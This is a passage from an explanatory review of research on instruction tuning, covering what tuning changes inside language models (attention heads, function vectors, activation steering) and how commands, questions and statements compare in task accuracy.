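Training on responses alone recovered most of the benefit of instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether this was because responses often begin by restating the question, which would reveal the missing instruction. They estimated that slightly under 10% of responses begin this way, and OLMo's result barely changed after they removed most of these restatements.

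Training on narrow data affected the style of answers less than one might expect. A model tuned on maths problems answered general questions in ordinary prose, though it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions did. Only the chess models kept to their training format, answering almost everything with a chess game.

These experiments are sometimes hard to place in the debate because the models received no varied instructions in training but clearly used the ones in the test. They could hardly have produced the right recipe without using the request for it. Like the ranking test described earlier, the results suggest that the base model had already learned which responses suit which instructions and needed only a small change to write them. The results also do not fit a simple "answer format" account, since poems are the wrong format for nearly every other request.

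Hewitt and colleagues got the base model Llama-2-7B to follow instructions with only three hand-written rules and no further training. The rules made the model increasingly likely to stop as its response grew longer, penalised repeated tokens, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. With these rules, it won 24.4% of comparisons, about as often as the best narrowly tuned Llama. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) similarly reports that instruction tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, taught models little beyond how to begin a response and which stylistic tokens to use.

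FLAN's "no template" version, by contrast, did badly. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap. Wei and colleagues measured performance on benchmark datasets, where a wrong guess about the task lowers the score, while the AI judge compared replies to open-ended requests that were mostly easy to interpret. The training also differed. The "no template" model learned to map bare inputs such as "The dog runs." to particular outputs, which could interfere with later instructions. Training on responses alone taught no such mapping. Llama-2 and OLMo are also newer models, and their pretraining may have included more text in the form of requests and answers, even where developers did not deliberately add instruction data.

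Newer work complicates the idea that training can do without the instruction text. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that tuning with the usual response-only loss left the probabilities of the training responses largely unchanged from the base model. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' view that tuning adds little new knowledge of which response goes with which instruction. But models performed better on other tasks and were more robust when the loss also counted the instruction's tokens, with their own weight. The instruction text therefore seems to contain something useful that the standard loss does not use. This experiment does not directly repeat the earlier ablations, because it changed how much models learned from the instructions rather than removing them.

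### A fixed set of examples from other tasks

A prompt can also improve instruction following without any training. Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, placed the same eight worked examples before every request. Each example contained an instruction, an input and an answer, and came from a classification task unrelated to the one being tested. Across 119 test tasks, this prefix raised scores by an average of 34.6% for base models and 12.3% for instruction-tuned models.

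The prefix contained no information about the new task, so any such information had to come from the request itself. To find out what the prefix contributed, Ye and colleagues replaced one component of its examples at a time with random text. They ran this test on the base version of GPT-3 with 12 tasks:

| Prefix | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.66 |
| Eight intact examples | 44.24 |
| Random inputs | 44.27 |
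| Random answers | 38.30 |
| Random instructions | 31.18 |

The prefix with random instructions lost almost all of the gain, even though its answers were intact. This suggests that the model needed to see instructions together with matching answers, not just what answers look like, and it is some of the better evidence that models learn from the instruction text.

Much of the benefit of those instructions, however, came from the sentence listing the answer choices. When Ye and colleagues added back only that sentence, the score rose from 31.18 to 38.92, more than half of the full effect. They suggest that the model learns a simple pattern, that the answer is one of the options named in the instruction, and so gives more weight to the instruction of the new task. This could also explain why examples from classification tasks helped even with tasks that require longer text.

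However, the prefix lowered the scores of two models tuned on large collections of tasks, FLAN-T5 and the 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML. FLAN-T5 tended to copy an answer from the examples, probably because its training had included worked examples of the same task as the request. How a model uses instructions and examples in a prompt therefore depends on how they were arranged in its training data.

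### When the instruction contradicts the obvious answer

Most of these experiments share a weakness: a model can often find the right answer without the instruction. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, designed a test in which guessing leads to the wrong answer. A verbalizer is the rule that assigns an answer word to each label. Li and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt, gave no worked examples, and used three kinds of rule:

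- Natural: answer "positive" for a positive film review and "negative" for a negative one.
- Neutral: answer "foo" for a positive review and "bar" for a negative one.
- Unnatural: answer "negative" for a positive review and "positive" for a negative one.

Even with the neutral rules, a model cannot guess the answer from the input alone, because nothing in a film review suggests "foo". Small models did worse with neutral rules than with natural ones. The strongest models of the time, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost equally well with both, so they must have used the text of the instruction.

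The unnatural rules help distinguish three kinds of behavior. Suppose a model classifies 95% of reviews correctly under the natural rule. Under the reversed rule, it should still score about 95% if it follows the instruction, about 50% if it answers at random, and about 5% if it classifies the reviews well but does not apply the reversal. A score far below chance therefore suggests that the model can do the task but is not following the instruction.

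ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged close to 50% across nine datasets when the prompt swapped the labels' usual names, but their results varied widely between datasets. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, ChatGPT scored 1 point higher with swapped labels than with normal ones, and GPT-4 scored only 5 points lower. On SICK, an inference dataset, ChatGPT fell by 96 points and GPT-4 by 99, so both must have been almost always right with normal labels and almost always wrong with swapped ones.

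The same model could thus follow an instruction against its usual habit on one task and fail to do so on another. If researchers had tested only natural rules, performance would have been excellent on both tasks, and the inference results would have looked like equally good evidence of instruction following. Other tuned models reversed their answers on film reviews when instructed to, so T0++'s success with a question about grammar does not show that tuned models never use the instruction text.

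The failure on inference also does not prove that the models did not use the rule. Judging whether one sentence follows from another and then reversing the label takes two steps, and a model that must answer immediately may complete only the first. When Li and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved greatly on inference and rose above chance overall. They still scored 16.8 and 24.3 points lower, respectively, than when they answered directly with natural labels.

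Both models were versions from March 2023. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so they may well do better with reversed labels. The evidence on training is also old, because none of the experiments that removed or altered instructions used a model newer than the February 2024 version of OLMo.

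## What instruction tuning changes inside the model

Tests of a model's answers can show that it uses an instruction, but not how. Researchers have therefore also studied the calculations that turn the prompt into an answer. They can do this only when developers have released a model's weights, and most of the models studied have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

### Layers and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and a feed-forward network to the vectors. The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and attention scores set how much comes from each token. The feed-forward network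 processes each token's vector separately. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

The model predicts the first word of its reply from the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. If the prompt is "Classify this review as positive or negative: I walked out after an hour", that vector must contain enough information about the task, the allowed labels and the review to make "Negative" likely. Attention heads move this information to the last token.

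Researchers can record these numbers and look for patterns that go with good answers. This evidence is correlational, because a head might be more active when the model answers correctly without helping it do so. To get causal evidence, researchers change the numbers partway through the calculation and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, for example, they save a head's output from one prompt and insert it while the model processes another.

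### Which prompt words a response depends on

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared the base model LLaMA-7B with Vicuna-7B, the same model after further training on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They measured how much each token in a response depends on each token in the prompt. In principle, one can delete a prompt token and see how far the probability of the response token falls:

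importance = p(response token | full context) − p(response token | context without the prompt token)

Repeating this for every token would be slow, so Wu and colleagues approximated it with a gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as the numbers that represent a prompt token change. For each response token, they rescaled the scores so that the most important prompt token got 10, and set scores of 7 or less to zero. They then gave each prompt token a density score:

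density = (sum of its scores) ÷ (sum of the fourth powers of its scores)^¼

A prompt token that scores 10 for a single response token has a density of 10 ÷ 10 = 1. One that scores 10 for each of sixteen response tokens has a density of 160 ÷ 20 = 8. Density is therefore higher for words that matter throughout the response than for words that matter only briefly.

Wu and colleagues marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether each response had followed it. The table shows the average density of the instruction words, further adjusted so that different prompts can be compared. LIMA's prompts come mainly from question-and-answer websites, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 prompts for testing chat models.

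| Prompts | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Vicuna's responses depended on the instruction more consistently when they followed it than when they didn't, and more consistently overall than LLaMA's. Density scores vary a lot within each group, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so the density of a single response is a poor guide to whether it followed the instruction.

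This evidence is correlational, and the comparison between the models is hard to interpret. A response that drifts off the task will depend less on the instruction, whatever caused the drift. LLaMA probably followed fewer of the instructions, and its lower density might simply reflect that. Comparing only the responses that followed the instruction would show whether Vicuna also uses the instruction differently when both models succeed. The marked instructions also included background sentences, so the scores do not measure how much a command verb contributes.

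### Instruction verbs in the attention heads

Wu and colleagues also studied verbs more directly, using the models' weights instead of their responses. For each attention head, they found pairs of related words that the head's weights tend to connect. They checked whether heads connected 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write", "create" and "classify", with more words after tuning, and used about 3,000 other frequent verbs as a comparison. The table shows the average percentage of heads in which a verb's number of pairs rose, counting only heads where that number changed. A figure of 50% means no overall tendency to rise or fall.

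| Layers | LLaMA, instruction verbs | LLaMA, other verbs | Mistral, instruction verbs | Mistral, other verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 68.9 | 52.7 |
| 9–16 | 62.3 | 50.7 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| 17–24 | 52.2 | 50.9 | 66.9 | 53.0 |
| 25–32 | 43.5 | 48.7 | 57.0 | 52.1 |

In both model families, the difference between instruction verbs and other verbs was statistically significant only in the first eight layers. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen connections to instruction verbs early in the model. Wu and colleagues did not test whether removing these connections makes the model follow instructions less well, so this evidence is also correlational.

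The analysis also used isolated words. "Classify this review" and "Your task is to classify this review" contain the same verb, so stronger connections to "classify" could help with both. If anything, this suggests that tuning makes the named action more prominent, in which case whether a prompt names the action would matter more than whether the verb is an imperative or an infinitive.

Instruction tuning changed the feed-forward networks only slightly. Wu and colleagues extracted the main directions in each network's weights, listed the words closest to each direction, and had ChatGPT label the lists. The share of directions relevant to writing rose from 51.5% in LLaMA to 53.5% in Vicuna, and the share for coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%. The share related to syntax did not change significantly, but a list of words is a crude way to detect grammatical knowledge, so this is only weak evidence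 that tuning leaves the model's handling of syntax unchanged.

### Attention with and without an instruction

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, tested whether an instruction changes how a model processes the text after it. They put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before sentences from five English science articles, then compared the attention scores among each sentence's own words with and without the prefix. The models were LLaMA and two tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna, each in 7- and 13-billion-parameter sizes.

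Gao and colleagues judged the size of each difference against the difference between two releases of Vicuna with the same training data and nearly the same training method. The instruction changed attention by more than this in all three models, especially in the early layers, so the base model, LLaMA, also responded to the instruction in some way. In deeper layers, the difference shrank in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. A prefix of five random words ("Cigarette first steel convenience champion.") did not produce this growth, so merely adding text before the sentence does not explain it.

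Tuning changed attention very little on sentences without an instruction. Only the larger Vicuna differed from LLaMA by more than the reference value. Tuning thus appears to have changed the models' attention more when an instruction was present.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change may help a model produce a suitable response, because the deeper layers are closer to the output. They did not test this, since they measured attention while the models processed the sentences but did not check whether the models then translated or paraphrased them. They also averaged over all the heads in a layer, which could hide large changes in a few heads. They call the result greater "sensitivity to instructions", but it concerns whether an instruction is present at all, which is closer to responsiveness than to wording sensitivity. Both prefixes were polite commands.

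### Function vectors from instructions and from examples

Researchers usually start causal experiments by asking where in the model the information about which task to do is located. One possible answer is a function vector, which they extract from a model as it performs a task and then add to the model's hidden states on a prompt that does not mention the task. If the model then does the task, the vector must contain some of that information.

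Researchers first extracted function vectors from prompts with worked examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used 50 simple tasks and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They had a large model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best.
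2. They ran the model on prompts it answered correctly and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
3. They replaced the instruction with uninformative text, such as a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.
4. They inserted each head's average output into the uninformative prompt, one head at a time, and measured the effect on the correct answer.
5. They added together the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks.

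The score in step 4 is

effect of a head = p(correct answer | uninformative prompt, with the head's average output inserted) − p(correct answer | uninformative prompt)

With the resulting vectors added to their hidden states, the best models' accuracy on prompts without instructions rose from below 20% to above 50%.

Davidson and colleagues compared the heads found using instructions with those found using examples. The two top-20 lists had only 4 heads in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B, and these counts were the same in the base and tuned versions of each model. Two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance, but most of the heads are different. The instruction heads also had smaller effects, which suggests that information from instructions is spread more widely through the model.

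The number of shared heads did not grow with tuning, but the heads specific to instructions tended to be in earlier layers in the tuned models. Vectors from instructions also generally worked better in tuned models. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, the vectors became more effective after instruction tuning and again after preference training. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. This suggests that instruction tuning and preference training each changed how the model represents tasks.

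Davidson and colleagues also added vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. This greatly improved accuracy in three base models, in some cases nearly to the level the vectors achieved in the tuned versions, but accuracy changed little or fell slightly in the Llama-3.2 models. The base models that improved could evidently do the tasks once they had the right internal signal. Instruction tuning may therefore have improved the models' ability to get this signal from the words of an instruction more than their ability to act on it. That would fit Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a small change is enough to make a base model follow instructions.

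The extraction method averaged over the five best instructions for each task, so it is well suited to finding what successful instructions have in common but not to explaining why a different phrasing fails.

### Heads whose outputs describe the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at failed phrasings more directly. They wanted to explain why, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms for the same words varied by a factor of up to four depending on the prompt.

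They converted the output of each attention head into the vocabulary tokens it most favored, as if that output were the final hidden state. For most heads this does not give an obvious description of the task, but for some it does:

| Prompt | Some of the tokens that one head favored |
|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | cities, towns |
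| The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | opposite, reverse |

The first three rows show the same head, so its output depends on the task. Yang and colleagues call such heads "lexical task heads". A head counts as one for a given task and prompt style if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words for the task. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, favor the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

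Across 17 tasks in the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, instructions and worked examples shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads. The criteria for these heads are fairly loose, since a head can qualify even if its output identifies the task in only one prompt in ten, and the researchers chose the lists of words themselves. The causal tests are more convincing. Yang and colleagues gave the model prompts that did not mention a task, such as "Japan:", and inserted the heads' average outputs from prompts about capital cities. The model then gave the capital more often. Averages from examples and from differently worded instructions had similar effects, but averages from prompts about currencies did not work. The inserted outputs recovered between about 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

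Yang and colleagues argue that some phrasings fail because they activate these heads too weakly. Suppose the task is to name the company that made the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The correct answer is "Dodge". If the signal for "company" is weak, the retrieval heads may instead favor another association with the car, such as the film's title. A stronger signal should make "Dodge" more likely relative to the film's title.

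Several results support this explanation. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of the shared heads, and those heads produced smaller outputs. Adding worked examples tended to increase the number of active heads or the size of their outputs, and one of these measures rose with accuracy in 14 of the 17 tasks. When Yang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, the model answered some of those prompts correctly, and more of the retrieval heads favored the right answer.

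The repair experiment shows that a stronger task signal can fix some failures. It does not prove that a weak signal caused them, because a strong enough signal might also overcome other problems. The successful and failed prompts may also have differed in difficulty. A model can fail on the Bluesmobile because the car is obscure, even if the same phrasing works for an iPhone. Comparing successful and failed phrasings of the same question would isolate the effect of wording.

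A prompt can also activate the wrong task. The example "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could pair the missile with its maker or with its country. Prompts containing this example activated the heads for "company" less and those for "country" more, and the model answered "America" for the Bluesmobile instead of naming its maker. Yang and colleagues tested ambiguity only with worked examples, but instructions might have a similar effect. For example, "What do you make of this review?" could activate a signal for giving an opinion alongside one for classification.

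### How different heads can share a task

The 73% overlap does not necessarily contradict Davidson and colleagues' finding that instructions and examples mostly use different heads, because the two studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer and kept one set of 20 for all tasks, while Yang and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, by the words the heads favored. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues found that their lexical task heads were largely separate from the 20 heads that contribute most to function vectors.

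A model can therefore use partly different heads to identify a task from an instruction than from examples, yet activate many of the same heads for "capital city" in both cases. The percentages are not directly comparable, and neither mechanism fully accounts for the model's performance. Lexical task heads recovered only about a tenth of performance on some tasks, and function vectors also left many answers wrong.

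Davidson and colleagues found that short and long instructions produced more similar activity in the shared heads than instructions and examples did. "Classify this review" and "Can you classify this review?" therefore probably activate mostly the same heads, and any difference in accuracy probably comes from how strongly they activate them. No one has shown this for these two forms.

### A limit on how far the output can move

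Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approached the problem mathematically, without trying to identify particular heads. Let h₀ and h₁ be a model's hidden states at some layer for two phrasings of the same question, and let g be the gradient of the answer's log-probability at h₀. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change in the hidden state would raise the log-probability fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. For a small difference between the hidden states,

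log p(answer | h₁) − log p(answer | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The right-hand side multiplies each number in g by the matching number in h₁ − h₀ and adds the results. This sum can never be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|log p(answer | h₁) − log p(answer | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

approximately. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 5 apart. The limit is then 0.5, so one phrasing can make the answer at most about 1.6 times as probable as the other. If they are 20 apart, the limit is 2, or a factor of about 7.4.

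Liu and Chu measured both quantities for 12 prompt templates in 11 small models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between phrasings grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the limit rose. By contrast, an image classifier they trained for comparison tended to bring pictures of the same kind of object closer together through much of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they push equivalent prompts apart.

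This conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. A high limit on the change in the answer's probability does not mean that the change is large. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, it has no effect to a first approximation, however large it is. That approximation holds only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled all of the classifier's vectors to length 1, so that no two could be more than 2 apart, but evidently did not scale the language models' vectors. The growing distance in the language models could therefore partly reflect longer vectors in the later layers.

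A higher average limit went with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but only within model families, each of which had just two or three members. A small experiment by Liu and Chu gives more direct evidence. At one layer, they replaced the hidden state for one phrasing with the hidden state for another. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49, or a factor of about 12, without this change. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 three quarters of the way, a factor of about 2. This shows that much of the effect of wording passes through these hidden states. Some reduction was to be expected, though, because giving two calculations the same intermediate result should make their outputs more alike.

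Liu and Chu also compared types of changes to the prompt. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing words with synonyms. At least with models of this size, a writer may therefore gain more from proofreading a prompt than from choosing between two similar verbs.

They also report that the template usually explained more of the variation in the model's output than the question did. However, some templates ended with "Answer:" and others stopped after the last option. For a base model such as GPT-2, which they tested, an answer letter naturally follows "Answer:" but does not necessarily follow a list of options. Part of the template's strong effect may therefore come from where the prompt stops rather than how it words the request.

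### Following an instruction that is not in the prompt

If a model represents an instruction as a direction in its hidden states, adding that direction should make it follow the instruction even when the prompt does not contain it. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested this with limits on the output, such as "Answer using lowercase letters only". They paired requests with and without such an instruction, for example "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and the same request followed by "Format the output as JSON", a structured data format. The steering vector is the average difference between the two hidden states at the last token:

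v = average of (h with instruction − h without instruction)

u = v ÷ ‖v‖

steered h = h + c × u

The number c sets the strength. For format instructions, the researchers chose c so that the hidden state's component along u would match its average when the instruction is present. Because they averaged over many requests, the facts about Messi should largely cancel out, leaving the request for JSON.

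Across four tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, outputs met the format requirement about 10% of the time when neither the instruction nor the vector was present. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%, which is causal evidence that the vector contains usable information about the instruction. It does not contain all of it, since the same models followed the written instruction 60% to 90% of the time. One reason is that averaging loses the details of some instructions. For example, a single vector for "end with this exact sentence" cannot specify a different sentence for each prompt.

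Increasing the strength of the brevity vector, c, shortened one model's film outline from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and finally 23. The experiment shows that brevity can vary continuously inside the model without any change to the prompt's wording, although a written instruction could ask for similar lengths.

Stolfo and colleagues made a vector from the average difference between prompts with and without an instruction such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". Adding this vector made the forbidden word more likely, apparently because mentioning the word affected the vector more than prohibiting it did. They got the intended effect by making a vector for including the word and subtracting it. A direction extracted from an instruction can therefore reflect the instruction's subject more than the action it requests.

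As in Davidson and colleagues' experiments, vectors from tuned models also worked in base models. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, they improved adherence more than the base model's own vectors did. This supports the idea that tuning mainly improves how a model gets the signal from the text.

### The command form and the meaning of the verb

None of these studies seems to separate the effect of the imperative form from the effect of the verb in it. Yang and colleagues' templates include commands ("Give me the antonym of the following word"), questions ("What word is the opposite of the word in the question?") and statements ("you need to output the capital city of that country"). But the command uses "antonym" and the question uses "opposite", so a head that favors words like "opposite" could be responding to the word instead of the sentence form.

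Liu and Chu's templates come closer to varying only the grammatical mood. One begins "Could you provide a response to the following question" and another "Please answer the following question". But the verb phrase and line breaks also differ, and both templates end with a command to reply with A, B, C or D.

The method for making steering vectors could provide a cleaner test. A researcher could pair "Classify this review as positive or negative" with "Can you classify this review as positive or negative?", build similar pairs for many other actions, such as translating and summarizing, and average the differences between the hidden states. The meanings of the verbs should largely cancel out, leaving a direction for the change from question to command. Adding this direction to new questions would show whether the command form improves adherence by itself. Because the two forms also differ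 in their opening words and punctuation, the researcher would need a control vector, made the same way from a change of equal length that keeps the grammatical mood the same, such as adding "Here is a request:" to the start of a command.

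## How commands, questions and statements compare in task accuracy

Studies of task accuracy have come closer to isolating grammatical mood than studies of hidden states. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) is the most detailed comparison, though it tested models that are weak by current standards. It used 550 manually written prompts, in parallel sets that differed in one property at a time, such as mood or tense.

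### Parallel prompts in three moods

The study covered three base models (LLaMA with 30 billion parameters and OPT with 1.3 and 30 billion) and two instruction-tuned ones. The tuned models were OPT-IML-1.3B and OPT-IML-30B, versions of OPT whose training included prompts from FLAN and PromptSource. There were two datasets for each of three tasks: film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), question answering (BoolQ and ARC-Easy) and natural language inference (RTE and CB). These are typical prompts:

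| Mood | Film reviews | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | You find this movie review positive. | You pick the correct answer. |
| Question | Do you find this movie review positive? | Could you pick the correct answer? |
| Command | Tell me if you find this movie review positive. | Pick the correct answer. |

Leidinger and colleagues describe ten prompts per mood and 500 test examples per dataset, but the actual numbers seem to vary. Their lists contain eight prompts per mood for film reviews and eleven or twelve for question answering. The 30-billion-parameter models' BoolQ scores for the mood prompts are all whole percentages, which suggests that comparison used about 100 examples.

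Every prompt ended with the possible answers, as in "Choices: yes or no? Answer:". The researchers counted the most probable of these answers as the model's choice, even if other words were more likely. For example, if a model gives "no" a probability of 0.05 and "yes" 0.03, its answer counts as "no", although it would probably have written neither. The scores therefore measure whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the other choices, and do not penalise it for failing to answer.

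The table gives the average accuracy of the three largest models with statements, questions and commands, in that order:

| Dataset | LLaMA-30B | OPT-30B | OPT-IML-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 82.5 / 83.4 / 83.7 | 76.2 / 79.9 / 79.1 | 91.1 / 92.3 / 92.7 |
| IMDB | 91.6 / 89.8 / 92.4 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 67.0 | 71.3 / 89.9 / 87.5 |
| BoolQ | 72.0 / 67.8 / 64.6 | 54.4 / 60.4 / 60.5 | 65.7 / 63.4 / 64.8 |
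| ARC-Easy | 73.2 / 75.4 / 74.7 | 29.7 / 31.7 / 30.5 | 68.8 / 68.3 / 69.2 |
| RTE | 53.3 / 57.6 / 57.7 | 51.2 / 51.0 / 52.4 | 68.0 / 69.6 / 70.2 |
| CB | 49.7 / 53.5 / 52.4 | 46.8 / 59.3 / 59.3 | 79.7 / 75.5 / 80.1 |

Statements had the lowest average accuracy in 17 of the 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, and the highest in only 3. Questions and commands each beat the other in 15. Most differences were small, but OPT-IML-30B scored 16 to 19 points lower on IMDB with statements than with questions or commands. LLaMA did best on BoolQ with statements and worst with commands.

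Flan-T5 XL, an instruction-tuned model with a different architecture, shows a similar pattern. In a smaller test on four datasets, its accuracy was 1 to 5 points lower with statements than with commands, and commands gave higher accuracy than questions on three of the four.

### Why some statements did badly

Many of the statements about film reviews also assert an answer. "You find this movie review positive" asserts that the review is positive, whereas the matching question does not. The assertion could lead a model to label too many negative reviews positive. With this statement as the prompt, OPT-IML-30B scored 59.6% on IMDB, where chance is 50%.

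Leidinger and colleagues also tested prompts with no instruction, which presumably still ended with the answer choices. OPT-IML-30B scored 86.2% on IMDB with these prompts, compared with an average of 71.3% with statements, so the statements seem to have misled the model. In question answering, where most statements describe an action ("You pick the correct answer") rather than assert anything about the solution, both OPT-IML models did about as well with statements as with questions or commands.

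It is unclear whether the models were agreeing with the assertion, because the study reports accuracy but not how often each model answered "yes". However, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how models respond to tag questions, says that earlier work by Braun rephrased classification questions as requests for agreement and found a bias towards "no".

Statements also differed greatly from one another. On SST-2, OPT-IML-1.3B scored 35.8% with "This is a good movie" and 92.0% with "The label for this movie review is positive". The second prompt is as accurate as a typical question, so the 64.3% average for statements is weak evidence about the effect of the indicative mood itself. This model's best prompt on IMDB was also a statement, "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie", which scored 97.6%. The same prompt scored 51.6% on SST-2, although both datasets consist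 of film reviews.

The answer choices are a further confound. Adding "Choices: yes or no? Answer:" makes a prompt a directive regardless of the mood of the sentence before it, so every prompt in the study was a directive. On CB, OPT-IML-30B scored 79.2% with no instruction, about the same as with statements or commands. On SST-2, it scored 37.0% with no instruction and over 91% with an instruction in any of the three moods. Without answer choices, accuracy with statements might be much lower than these results suggest, particularly for a base model.

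### Commands against "Could you" requests

The question-answering prompts allow a cleaner comparison. Eight commands, such as "Pick the correct answer", have a counterpart that adds only "Could you". The table averages the published scores for these eight pairs:

| Model | BoolQ, "Could you" | BoolQ, command | ARC-Easy, "Could you" | ARC-Easy, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
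| OPT-30B | 68.1 | 68.1 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| OPT-IML-30B | 68.3 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 67.3 |

The two base models did as well or better with "Could you", while the tuned model, OPT-IML-30B, did better with commands. It scored higher with the command in all eight pairs on BoolQ and in seven on ARC-Easy, with one tie. This is some of the best evidence in the study that an explicit command can help, but the advantage is only 2 or 3 points. The eight pairs also share the same test questions, apparently about 100 per dataset, so two or three borderline questions could account for most of the advantage. OPT-IML-1.3B showed almost no difference on either dataset.

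### Whether tuning widened the gap between moods

If instruction tuning made models more dependent on directive wording, statements should fall further behind in the tuned models. Leidinger and colleagues found that in most cases the gap did not widen dramatically. The next table shows the average accuracy with questions and commands minus the accuracy with statements, in percentage points:

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B | OPT-IML-1.3B | OPT-30B | OPT-IML-30B |
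|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| IMDB | −5.7 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 17.4 |
| BoolQ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6.1 | −1.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| RTE | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| CB | 3.3 | −0.4 | 12.5 | −1.9 |

The size of the accuracy gap between moods, ignoring which scored higher, grew by more than 2 points in two of the twelve comparisons and shrank by more than 2 points in four. Some of these comparisons are uninformative. For example, OPT-30B scored about 51% on RTE, where chance is 50%, so a bad phrasing had little room to lower its accuracy.

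Neither of the two large increases extended to statements. On SST-2, tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy with commands from 77% to 92% but left its accuracy with statements at about 64%. On IMDB, it raised the larger model's accuracy with questions from 70% to 90% but barely changed its accuracy with statements. Both datasets were part of OPT-IML's tuning data, and the PromptSource templates described earlier mostly use questions and commands. Perhaps the models learned to do these tasks with those familiar wordings, and the skill did not carry over to statements. But the larger model did not show this pattern on SST-2, nor did the smaller one on IMDB, so this is at best part of the explanation.

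### Tense, modal verbs and rare words

Changing only the modal verb sometimes affected accuracy more than changing the grammatical mood. Replacing "must" with "might" in questions such as "Must you find this movie review positive?" lowered OPT-30B's accuracy on SST-2 from 82.9% to 66.0%. LLaMA scored 75.5% with "must" and 86.0% with "would". Both tuned models stayed between 92% and 93% on SST-2 with all seven modal verbs, though OPT-IML-30B varied by about 4 points on IMDB and CB.

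No tense was consistently best, and neither was the active or the passive voice. Present-tense questions are common in instruction data, but on IMDB, OPT-IML-30B scored about 90% with the present tense and 96% with both the past ("Did you find this movie review positive?") and the future ("Will you find this movie review positive?"), even though both are odd questions to ask a model that is reading the review now.

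Unusual synonyms often did not lower accuracy. OPT-IML-30B's accuracy on IMDB rose from 88.8% with "review" to 92.9% with "appraisal" and 93.1% with "commentary", although most of its training prompts for this kind of task contained "review". But OPT-30B's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 80.8% to 64.3% when "commentary" replaced "review".

Leidinger and colleagues checked whether models simply do better with text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

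perplexity = exp(−[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …] ÷ N)

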